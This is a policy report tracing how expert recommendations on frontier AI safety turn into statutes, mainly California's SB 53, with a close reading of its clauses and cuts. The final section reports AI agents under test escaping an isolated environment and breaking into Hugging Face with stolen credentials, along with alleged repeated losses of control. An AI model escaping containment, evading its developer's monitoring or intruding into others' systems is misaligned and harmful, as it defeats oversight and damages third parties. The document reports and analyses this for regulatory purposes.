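# How Expert Recommendations on AI Safety Become Binding Law

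## How a recommendation becomes a statute

Governments that want to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often ask expert bodies what the law should say. These bodies are commissions, working groups, inquiries or law reform agencies outside the ordinary civil service. Several have advised on AI safety, meaning the prevention of serious harm from the misuse or malfunction of AI systems or from people losing control of them. Much of their advice concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which statutes usually define by the computing power used to train them.

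An expert recommendation is not legally binding. A developer has a legal duty only once a legislature has passed a statute (primary legislation) and the relevant provision has taken effect, and the duty means little in practice unless some authority can enforce it. Many people work on the text before it becomes law, and the law usually covers less than the experts advised. In this report, "narrowing" means any change, wise or not, that reduces who a law covers, what they must do or what the state can do to enforce it. The "implementation gap" is the difference between what a government accepted and what is in force and enforced. It varies considerably with the kind of body that gave the advice.

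### Advice and evidence

Some expert reports make no recommendations. The main example in AI safety is the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published in February 2026. Governments created the series after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England to provide evidence for decisions about general-purpose AI. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, supplied part of the secretariat, but the writing team had full discretion over the content. Bengio and colleagues state that they make no specific policy recommendations, and the advisory panel endorses no regulatory approach.

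Bengio and colleagues say that their report makes no recommendations, but readers still treat it as advice. The International Institute for Sustainable Development titled its summary *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* and listed measures that the report "calls for". The mistake is understandable, since describing a safeguard can look much like urging one. The distinction matters for anyone tracing advice into law. A legislator can cite the report as evidence that a risk exists, but it contains no recommendations for a government to weaken. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also assesses evidence, over a wider range of concerns. A body with a mandate to recommend, by contrast, proposes action that the state can accept, refuse or weaken.

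### The path in Britain

Britain has a Westminster system, in which ministers sit in the legislature and normally command a majority there. The expert body delivers its report to the minister who commissioned it. Officials in the minister's department then prepare a government response, which sorts the recommendations into those the government accepts, rejects or accepts "in principle". Accepting a recommendation "in principle" commits the minister to its aim but not to any particular wording.

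A government that accepts a recommendation must still decide separately whether to legislate. The UK Government's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025) says a department should first ask whether it can reach its aim by administrative means. If it cannot, it bids for a place for its bill in the next parliamentary session. A committee of Cabinet ministers ranks the bids by political importance, urgency and how well prepared they are, and it usually receives about twice as many bids as there are places. A government can therefore accept a recommendation in good faith and never introduce a bill. Until the committee has agreed to a bill, ministers may promise no more than to legislate "when parliamentary time allows".

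Another Cabinet committee must agree the policy itself before officials send drafting instructions to the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, a group of government lawyers within the Cabinet Office who draft bills. The instructions explain the policy, the existing law and the changes the department wants. *Guidance on instructing Counsel*, by George, Leslie and colleagues, helps officials with problems that recur across bills, and drafters from all four of the UK's drafting offices maintain it.

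Officials settle much of a recommendation's fate at this stage, out of public view. The UK Government warns them that a bill needs far more detailed policy than other measures do, and that they will probably have to revise the policy, sometimes substantially, after lawyers and other departments comment. The drafter usually sends back a first draft with a letter of questions. Where the instructions leave a gap, the drafter must ask or guess. Delay can also stop a bill. In New Zealand, which also has a Westminster system, the prime minister's department (DPMC, 2017) gave late policy work and late drafting instructions as examples of why a bill with a place in the programme had failed to proceed.

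Parliament normally debates the text only after a minister introduces the bill, although the government sometimes publishes a draft first. Each House debates the principles, examines the clauses in committee and considers amendments at a report stage. Ministers, opposition members and backbenchers can propose amendments, and lobbyists offer wording to any of them. Ministers need clearance from their colleagues before they accept an outsider's amendment. If the two Houses reach a deadlock in which neither offers an alternative, the bill falls. Otherwise it goes to Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval, and becomes an Act.

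An Act may still change nothing for years. Its provisions take legal effect at commencement, which by default is the day of Royal Assent. But the UK Government's rule is that no substantive provision should start within two months of Royal Assent, and many Acts let a minister choose the date. The practical detail is often left to secondary legislation, which ministers or agencies make under a power in the statute. Departments tend to disband bill teams soon after Royal Assent, which the UK Government calls unfortunate because so much work remains. A regulator must then hire staff, issue guidance and investigate breaches. Three to five years after Royal Assent, the department normally sends Parliament a memorandum on how the Act has worked. This practice began in response to a complaint that nobody was paying enough attention to whether departments had implemented Acts well, or at all.

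### California and the European Union

The same stages exist elsewhere, but different people control them.

| Stage | Britain | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the report | Department publishes one | None necessary | No single fixed form |
| Policy decision | Cabinet committees | The legislator who carries the bill | The Commissioners together |
| First text | Parliamentary Counsel, on a department's instructions | Legislative Counsel, often from an outside group's draft | Commission officials |
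| Amendment | Both Houses, usually with a government majority in the Commons | Committees and floor votes in both chambers | Parliament and Council, then joint negotiation |
| Enactment | Royal Assent | Governor's signature, inaction or an overridden veto | Adoption by Parliament and Council |
| Start | Date in the Act, or a minister's order | Usually 1 January of the next year | Dates of application in the text |
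| Detailed rules | Ministers | State agencies | Mainly the Commission |
| Enforcement | Regulators and prosecutors | Attorney General or an agency | National authorities, and the Commission for some duties |

In California, legislators introduce bills, and the governor cannot. Legislators often act at the request of a company, union or campaign group that has already written a draft, so an expert report's recommendations can become law without any official response to the report. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models, began as a legislator's bill. The legislature's policy committees examine a bill first, followed by its appropriations committees, which can stop it because of its cost. No Cabinet committee reviews the policy beforehand. The governor acts last and, except for spending items, must sign or veto the whole bill. Because a veto is possible, the governor's office has a say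 over amendments while the bill is still in the legislature. Congress can pre-empt state law, meaning that it can bar the states from legislating on a subject.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has a near-monopoly on proposing EU legislation, and expert groups have most influence while its officials are preparing a proposal. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, each settle a position on the text. Their negotiators then meet the Commission in closed sessions called trilogues to agree a common version. An EU regulation binds people directly in every member state, whereas a directive obliges each state to pass its own law. A regulation enters into force soon after publication, but its duties may apply only years later, and legislators can postpone them further.

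These arrangements affect how much the public can learn about how a recommendation was narrowed. A British department can drop half of a recommendation before any legislative text exists, and the public sees only the result. California publishes each amended version of a bill, so readers can trace a deletion to a particular committee or week, but they can't always find out who asked for it. In the EU, the three institutions' opening positions are public, but most of their bargaining is not.

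### Five questions

A bill can keep a report's vocabulary while losing its substance, so titles and statements of purpose are poor evidence of what survived. Five questions, put to the recommendation and then to the statute, give a better comparison:

1. Whom does the law cover?
2. What must they do?
3. What may the state do?
4. What is the penalty for a breach?
5. When does the duty start?

A law's effect depends on its coverage, duties, penalties and start date together. A heavy penalty does little if the law doesn't cover anyone likely to cause the harm, and even a broad duty binds nobody if it never takes effect.

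Take an invented recommendation: developers should have dangerous models checked by outsiders. It leaves open which developers, how dangerous, who counts as an outsider, what the check involves and what happens when a model fails. A drafter with firm instructions might produce this:

> (1) A developer must not release a frontier model unless an approved auditor has examined it and given the developer a written report. (2) "Frontier model" means an AI model whose training used 10²⁵ floating-point operations or more. "Approved auditor" means a person whom the Regulator has approved and who has no financial interest in the developer. (3) The developer must send the whole report to the Regulator at least 30 days before release. (4) The Regulator may prohibit the release if it considers that the model poses a serious risk to human life. (5) A developer that breaches this section is liable to a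 penalty of up to 5% of its worldwide annual revenue. (6) This section comes into force 12 months after Royal Assent.

Floating-point operations are single arithmetic steps, and their total measures how much computation the training consumed. Another drafter, with other instructions, might answer the same recommendation like this:

> (1) A large developer must take reasonable steps to assess the risks of its models, and may appoint an outside person to assist.
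>
> (2) "Large developer" means a developer that has trained a model using 10²⁶ floating-point operations or more and had revenue of £500 million or more in its last financial year.
>
> (3) A large developer must publish a summary of any outside assessment, but may leave out anything it considers a trade secret.
>
> (4) The Secretary of State may by regulations provide for penalties.
>
> (5) This section comes into force on the day the Secretary of State appoints by regulations.

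A minister could present either clause as a law on outside checks.

The word "may" weakens the weak clause the most. Developers are already free to hire outside assessors, so permission to do so adds nothing. The UK Government tells departments to keep such provisions out of bills, because courts assume that Parliament legislates for a purpose and may give them an unintended effect. When "may" applies to the state, it can create a new power. The Regulator in the strong clause could not lawfully block a release without subsection (4), though it can choose not to use that power. The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel's *Drafting guidance* (2024) uses "must" for a minister's duty to give a notice and "may" for a minister's choice to issue a licence, and it discourages the old legislative "shall".

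The word "reasonable" leaves whoever later judges the case, rather than the legislature, to decide how much care is enough. Under the weak clause, a developer that tested its own model and hired no auditor could argue that it had done enough, and an enforcer would have to prove otherwise. But what counts as reasonable can rise as careful developers improve their methods, while a fixed procedure becomes outdated. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use. An auditor's report based on tests that the model had recognised would satisfy the strong clause as it stands. That clause would also need a standard for the examination, and "reasonable care" might be the best one available.

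A scope threshold is a number that decides who a law covers. Suppose that developer A trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and earns £10 billion a year, B used 2 × 10²⁶ and earns £200 million, and C used 4 × 10²⁵ and earns £50 billion. The strong clause covers all three. The weak clause covers only A, since B fails the revenue test and C fails the computing test. Changing "and" to "or" in the weak clause would bring B and C back. Neither number measures danger, which was the experts' concern. The gap between the thresholds and the danger may be growing, because Bengio and colleagues find that capability gains come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after initial training. Whether a threshold reflects those gains depends on which computation the statute counts.

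A clause on trade secrets has to settle who may see the information and who decides what is secret. The weak clause lets the developer decide and gives the Regulator no fuller copy, which would leave outsiders about where voluntary practice has left them. According to the Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025), a summary of an interim update to the international report, 12 companies published frontier safety frameworks in 2025, but outsiders struggle to verify the commitments in them. A middle version would let the developer redact the public summary but require it to give reasons and send the Regulator everything.

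The commencement power in the last line of the weak clause can stop the whole clause from taking effect. If no minister ever appoints a day, the section stays in the statute but binds nobody, without any legislator having to vote against it. The fixed date in the strong clause is also risky. If the Regulator has approved no auditors after 12 months, subsection (1) bans every new frontier model, which the experts never proposed. Drafters can address both problems with a long-stop, under which the section starts on the day the minister appoints or two years after Royal Assent, whichever is earlier.

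### When narrowing is legitimate

Experts write for readers who can fill in what they meant. A court deciding whether to fine a company has less freedom to do that, and the company needs to know its duty beforehand. The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel's fundamental requirement is that a draft be accurate and effective, and it prefers precise words to vague ones. Officials must deal with gaps, inconsistencies and ambiguities before they instruct a drafter. "Dangerous models" has to become a number, a list or a test that someone can apply, and any of these will leave out some models the experts had in mind. The need for certainty justifies having a threshold, but 10²⁵ is as certain as 10²⁶, so a government that chooses the higher figure should give a further reason for it.

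A recommendation can also be unlawful. In Britain the minister in charge of a bill must sign a statement about its compatibility with the European Convention on Human Rights, and a power to enter a developer's offices without a warrant or any safeguard would be hard to defend. American legislators must consider constitutional limits on forcing companies to speak and, in the states, pre-emption by federal law. EU legislators can act only where the treaties give them competence, and only as far as their aim requires.

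Limits on money and testing capacity also narrow recommendations as they become law. Experts can recommend a new regulator without saying how to fund it, but a British department should have the Treasury's agreement to the public cost before it asks the rest of the government to approve the policy. The department must also usually publish an assessment of the impact on business. If a country has only three competent testing firms, a testing requirement may work for three developers, but applying it to three hundred would produce a queue or a trade in worthless certificates.

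Finally, the experts may be wrong, or their report may be out of date by the time there is a bill. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence leave people exposed to serious harm. Deciding when to act is partly a judgment about whose risk to accept and in exchange for what, and elected legislators are entitled to judge differently from a panel of specialists.

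Any of these reasons can also be an excuse. The statute can read the same whether legislators made a cut to satisfy a lobbyist or on legal advice, so readers have to judge whether the reason justifies the size of the change. For example, concern for trade secrets supports redacting a public summary, but not keeping the full report from a regulator whose staff already have a legal duty of confidentiality.

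## California's 2025 expert report and SB 53

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, is unusually easy to trace to an expert report, partly because legislative staff publish an analysis of a bill before each committee hearing. The governor vetoed a stricter bill and then commissioned the report, and SB 53 followed. Its supporters presented it as putting the report's advice into law. That description was more accurate in July 2025 than in September, when legislators narrowed the bill in at least thirteen ways, some of which removed measures the experts had supported.

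### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047 of 2024, would have applied to models that took 10²⁶ floating-point operations and more than $100 million to train. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of the successor bill for a hearing on 11 September 2025, summarises SB 1047's requirements. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, cyber security safeguards and the ability to shut the whole model down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance.

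Under the bill, a Board of Frontier Models would also have issued guidance, set auditing standards and updated the definition of a covered model by regulation. The Attorney General could have demanded unredacted records and asked a court for damages or an order against the developer. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to find out whether their customers meant to train a covered model.

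Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he wanted safety protocols backed by clear and enforceable consequences. But he wrote that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted a law informed by an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

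Newsom's objection about size applies at least as well to SB 53, which he later signed, as to the bill he vetoed. SB 53 kept the same computing threshold and reserved its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The expert report mainly addressed his objection about evidence.

### What the working group advised

In the month of the veto, Newsom asked three people to help the state develop an approach to generative AI, including "guardrails" against material risks. They were Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. They led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. The governor chose the leaders and the subject,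 but they and the scholars who helped them wrote as individuals, not on behalf of their institutions.

The group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and asked for comments through a five-question form. One response was the AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*. Twenty-four named experts also reviewed the draft, including Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. The group published its final advice on 17 June as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

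The report neither supports nor opposes any bill. It offers principles that officials "could consider", and its advice is much firmer on some subjects than on others.

The experts were firmest on transparency, which they thought should begin with requiring companies to publish information under clear standards written by policymakers. They said the public knows too little about how companies acquire data, what safety and security practices they follow, how they test models before release, and what effects the models have afterward. They based much of their argument on a comparison with the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about lung cancer. They also held that transparency is not sufficient, because a developer can disclose only what it knows.

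That is why they called third-party risk assessment "essential". They argued that thousands of outsiders are willing to test models, and that these people are more varied than a company's own staff and have no commercial ties to it. They favoured safe harbours, which legally protect outsiders who test a model. People who commented on the draft had warned that the evaluation industry was immature, with few standards and poor access to models. The passages that the Assembly committee later quoted contain a strong case for outside checks but no call for a compulsory yearly audit.

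The report clearly supported incident reporting but was flexible about its design. It preferred mandatory reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for users. On whistleblowers, it said only that policymakers "may consider" protecting people who report a risk that violates a company's own safety policy but no law.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy mostly offered warnings about thresholds. It said that if legislators used training computation at all, it might work best as an easy first filter to find developers to examine more closely. It cited the EU's AI Act, which starts from 10²⁵ operations but lets the regulator consider other measures. It cautioned against the usual tests of company size, because a small company such as China's DeepSeek can build an influential and risky model, while a rich company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. Whatever test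 legislators chose, the report said, someone should be able to revise the number and replace the measure.

The report's advice is so loosely worded that legislators could claim almost any disclosure law follows it. Comparing the report's arguments with each clause that legislators kept or removed is therefore more useful than checking whether SB 53 follows the advice.

### How the bill changed

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the Senate passed it by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May. At that point the bill dealt with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the transparency duties for developers came from later amendments in the Assembly, the lower house. Wiener turned it into a transparency bill on 8 July, three weeks after the final report. Three campaign groups sponsored it: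 Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action.

Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought parts of that version were too weak. Their 16 July analysis records amendments that Wiener accepted. These required yearly independent audits from 2030, set a scale of penalties, and required a report to the Attorney General when a model first crossed one of its developer's own danger thresholds. They also lowered the number of casualties in the definition of catastrophic risk from more than 100 to more than 50.

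In one July amendment, however, the committee added a $100 million revenue test to spare small companies, citing the working group's doubts about relying on computation. The working group had expressed even stronger doubts about revenue-style tests.

After the September cuts to the bill, the Assembly passed it by 45 votes to 7 on 12 September, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

### What the Act requires

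The enacted text of SB 53, reproduced unofficially in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it covers some of the improvement made after initial training. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer".

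All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model, covering basic facts such as its release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, or retaliate against the safety staff whom the Act protects.

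Large developers have further duties:

- They must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they approach ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and risks from their own internal use of a model. They must review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.
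- Their report on each new model must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.
- They must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.
- They must run an anonymous internal channel for staff who want to raise concerns.

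The Act sets no technical safety standard, and no state body can use it to delay or stop a release. A developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must explain the redaction and keep the original for five years. SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General an express right to see the original, but the Act does not. Two clauses merely encourage developers to disclose more.

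The Act took effect on 1 January 2026 under California's usual rule, but its section on CalCompute becomes operative only if the legislature funds it. Enforcement also requires funding. The state Department of Justice estimated that it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year under an earlier version, which would have sent it the incident reports, and said that it could not absorb the cost.

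### The thirteen cuts

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the cuts in September and explained them only as a way "to address opposition concerns", without naming who had asked for which. The best public evidence of who did is two letters the committee printed in July, one from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, and one from a coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet. Even where a cut matches a request, the letter may not have caused it, and others, including the governor's office, may have pressed for changes in private.

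| Change in September 2025 | What the experts had advised | Did the July letters ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| No yearly independent audit from 2030 | Outside assessment is "essential"; no yearly audit in the passages the committee quoted | No |
| Revenue test raised from $100 million to $500 million | Caution against tests of company size | No; the coalition disliked any size test |
| Models below the computing threshold excluded | Use computation as a first filter, if at all | In part: the coalition wanted a definition of "frontier" |
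| Attorney General loses power to redefine who is covered | Have a way to update both numbers and measures | Yes |
| Narrower definitions; "dangerous capability" folded into "catastrophic risk" | Focus on risks beyond those of earlier technology; no definitions of this kind cited | Yes |
| Exemptions for publicly available information, lost share value and lawful federal activity | The focus on added risk supports the first | Yes for the first, apparently for the third |
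| Detailed safety protocols become simpler frameworks, for large developers only | Disclose risks, safeguards and the reasoning behind safety claims | Yes, as to the detail |
| Some incidents reportable only if harm results | Combine compulsory and voluntary reporting; near misses are useful | In part: they wanted clearer triggers |
| Good-faith exception to the ban on false statements | Nothing that the committee cited | Yes, and the coalition wanted a stronger one |
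| Top penalty cut from $10 million to $1 million | Nothing that the committee cited | No |
| Contractors lose whistleblower protection | Advice on what people may report; nothing cited on contractors | In part |
| Cities and counties barred from making their own rules | Avoid a patchwork of rules, in general terms | No |
| Assessments of internal use go to the state in confidence instead of to the public | Oversight of internal testing is "critical" | In part: they objected to detailed publication |

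The change to the revenue test reduced the duties of some developers and extended basic duties to others. Under the July text, a developer that had crossed the computing threshold and earned $300 million a year would have had every duty in the bill. Under the Act, it has only the basic ones. A developer above the same threshold that earns $50 million would have had no duties under the July text and now has the basic ones. Covering these smaller companies partly answers the DeepSeek objection. But the Act's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident breaks the law without facing a fine under the Act.

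The power the Attorney General lost had always been limited to developers with large resources. The coalition argued that legislators, not an official without technical expertise, should decide whom a law covers. Under the Act, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, beginning by 1 January 2027, but the definitions change only if the legislature passes another bill. California can still update the law, as Bommasani and colleagues had urged, but through a slower process, although they had asked for speed in this field.

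The new definition of catastrophic risk covers fewer cyberattacks than the July text did, which the committee's one-line summary does not make clear. The July text counted a model's ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The Act counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If criminals use a model as an expert assistant and direct the attack themselves, the harm appears to fall outside the definition, even if it exceeds $1 billion. Expert assistance still counts for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The coalition had objected to the words "assist in a cyberattack", arguing that existing software can do that too, which is a reasonable use of the experts' test of added risk. But the experts had also said that evidence of the danger from AI-enabled hacking was growing.

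The disclosure requirements became vaguer after July. The July text required a developer to describe its testing and safeguards "in specific detail", while the Act requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. A developer no longer has to explain why it decided to release a model, a duty that the bill's sponsors had traced to the experts' advice on safety reasoning. It also need not say what limits it placed on outside evaluators, or whether it can shut a model down. Trade secrets and security explain some of this, since a published account of a company's defences could help an attacker, but they don't explain why a developer may withhold the conditions it set for its evaluators. Legislators made the bill stricter in another respect in September, when they added the words "comply with". The July text required developers to write, implement and publish their protocols, and the Act makes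 failure to follow them a specific ground for a penalty.

Incident reporting lost much of its value as an early warning. Under the July text, developers had to report any theft of a model's weights. Under the Act, they have to report a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury, by which time the thief may have had the model for months. They no longer have to report when a model first crosses a danger threshold. Nor do they have to report a loss of control that damages only property, unless the damage amounts to a catastrophic risk. They must still report a model that deceives them to get round their controls, even if no one is injured, provided that the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Most "near misses" now fall outside the reporting duty, although in July the committee had quoted a passage in which the experts praised other industries' systems for collecting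 them.

The legislature went further than the coalition's letter had asked by leaving contractors out of the Act's whistleblower protections. The coalition had opposed redefining "employee" to include contractors, because that might confuse employment law, but it suggested protecting both groups under a new term, "covered person". The Act protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The committee noted that this leaves outside testers and auditors unprotected, though they are often best placed to see a problem. Other employees keep whatever protection they have under California's general whistleblower law. Like the July text, the Act also lacks the safe harbour for outside evaluators that the experts favoured.

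Committee staff revised their description of the bill to match. In July they wrote that it incorporated "major provisions and recommendations" from the working group, and in September they changed this to "some of the Working Group's recommendations". The legislature's findings in the opening section also changed, from "growing evidence" of catastrophic risk to "concern" about it.

### Penalties by example

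SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for a repeat violation. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the caps would have been $10 million and $30 million. They would rarely have been much lower, because the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million. For a $1 billion training run, they would have been $100 million and $300 million. SB 53 caps the penalty for one violation at $1 million, whatever the model cost to train. That is 0.002% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion.

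SB 1047's penalty would have applied when a model had killed or injured someone, damaged or stolen property, or created an imminent risk to public safety. SB 53's penalty applies when a large developer fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or when it makes a false statement, whether or not anyone is hurt. A developer that met all these duties would owe no penalty under SB 53 even if its model caused a disaster, although it could still face claims under other laws. SB 53 does not define "violation", so a court may have to decide whether a document published 30 days late counts as one violation or many.

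In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had proposed the $10 million penalty only for the worst repeat offences, so the fall to $1 million was not uniform across offences.

| Breach by a large developer | Most it could pay, July text | Most it can pay, the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, with no danger to life (for example, a late document) | $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first breach | $1 million |
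| Knowing with no danger, or unknowing with danger | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with danger, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, with danger, again | $10 million | $1 million |

The cap fell in one row, stayed the same in another and rose in the other two. The Act requires the amount to depend on how severe the violation is, so a court should not fine anyone $1 million for a late document. The trade coalition still complained in September that a court could, and that developers had no period to correct mistakes.

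### Errors in a legal summary

Some summaries of the Act are wrong. The Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organisation that tracks state AI laws, says in *California's SB 53* that the Act protects "employees or contractors" from retaliation, but the enacted text protects only covered employees. The Forum's summary matches the July text on this point, which may be the source of the mistake.

The same summary treats any one of four things as a "catastrophic risk": mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, help with a weapon, autonomous crime, or escape from control. The Act requires a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident that also involves one of the last three behaviours on that list. On the Forum's reading, a model that might help someone make a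 weapon capable of killing five people would pose a catastrophic risk, but under the Act it would not. A model whose bad medical advice might kill hundreds would also fall outside the Act's definition, because giving bad advice is not one of the three behaviours.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection got both points right, though its synopsis uses the loose phrase "more than 50 deaths" when the Act also counts serious injuries.

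### The argument over the lighter law

When he signed the Act, Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework. The fullest defence from inside the industry came from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In its letter to the committee, it praised the use of disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It also argued that, although several leading companies already published safety frameworks voluntarily, each would be tempted to cut back to keep up with rivals as models grew more powerful. A legal duty would remove that temptation for all of them. This is a good argument for making existing practice compulsory, but it doesn't justify limiting the law to that practice.

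The experts' reasoning partly supports the lighter law. They thought the scientific evidence on AI was still immature, so they recommended policies that generate evidence, which a disclosure law does at low cost. If the legislature had set detailed technical standards in 2025, it might well have chosen the wrong ones. But the experts also wanted independent verification, and called their approach "trust but verify". The Act requires a good deal of disclosure but little independent verification.

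Most of the trade associations remained opposed, or opposed unless the bill changed further. Chamber of Progress had argued in July that developers would spend their time documenting speculative harms. In its September letter, the coalition argued that the bill should focus on the danger of the model rather than the size of the developer, and accurately quoted the working group in support.

The clearest case that the law is too weak is in the committee's own July analysis. Staff wrote that a teacher would not let students grade their own exams, and that the public should not expect developers to assess themselves without independent oversight. The dropped audit bears directly on the Act's central duty. Because a company writes its own framework and can face a penalty for breaking it, it has a reason to make few promises and keep them vague. The auditor would have had to report any part of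 a company's protocol that was too unclear to tell whether the company had complied. Without an auditor, the Attorney General would have to notice the problem and go to court over it.

The best reason for leaving audits out is that the auditing industry is immature, but the July text had already allowed for this by delaying the duty until 2030. The delay can also support the legislature's choice, because deleting a duty that would not have started for more than four years changes no one's obligations until then, and a later legislature will know more about what auditors can do. But audit firms and developers no longer have a fixed date to prepare for, and the committee had included the date partly to encourage the auditing market to grow.

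## California's 2026 expert report

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. By September, several AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped their developers' test environments and attacked other organisations. State officials had concluded that SB 53 did not require the best-known attack to be reported, and Governor Newsom was asking state agencies how to strengthen the law.

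### The Hugging Face breach under SB 53

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, in the state's view, the breach did not meet SB 53's threshold.

The Act's definition of a "critical safety incident" has four clauses, and an incident has to meet only one. The assessment below is a reading of the enacted text that AGORA reproduces, not a court's ruling, and it assumes that the models were large enough to count as frontier models. The facts come mainly from Hugging Face's reconstruction, which IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises.

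1. **Access to, or theft or alteration of, a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or bodily injury.** Not met. The only customer content that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed was five datasets, and the reported harm was to computer systems, not people.
2. **Harm from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk.** Not met, on the natural reading. The agents' conduct fits two of the three behaviours in the definition of catastrophic risk, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control. But the risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and nothing near that happened.
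3. **Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.** Not met. OpenAI lost control, but nobody was reported hurt.
4. **Deception of the developer by a frontier model to get round its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arguable.

Only the fourth clause has a real chance of covering the breach, because it requires no injury. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) omits this clause, describing the Act as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that materialise.

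The main difficulty is the word "deceptive", because the agents found a technical route out of the test environment, and escaping through a flaw is not necessarily deceit. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), they also used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face, but the clause covers only deception of the developer. The exception for tests probably wouldn't help OpenAI, because the test measured whether agents could find and exploit software flaws, not whether they would evade OpenAI's own controls. Whether the episode showed "materially increased catastrophic risk" is open to dispute, since the agents attacked an outside company without supervision, but the main model was running with reduced safeguards.

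The breach therefore does not clearly meet any of the clauses, and it meets the fourth only if there is evidence that the agents deceived OpenAI. The state's view was defensible, though it might have been less so under the July 2025 text, which also counted a loss of control that damaged only property.

### SB 53 in its first year

The number of incidents developers have reported under SB 53 is not yet public. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to send the Legislature its first anonymised totals until 2027. There is also no public sign of a penalty under the Act.

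The state's main legal action over the breach relies on laws other than SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. He called the incident "entirely foreseeable", according to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026). News reports describe claims of unfair competition and public nuisance. California wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, and a $2,500 penalty from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation it proves. It would have to prove 200 violations against both entities to reach $1 million, the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53.

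The complaint also suggests that the state learns little from voluntary disclosure. It alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control but told investigators of more than 80. IBTimes UK points out that this does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegation. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major laboratory has found, and that OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with it.

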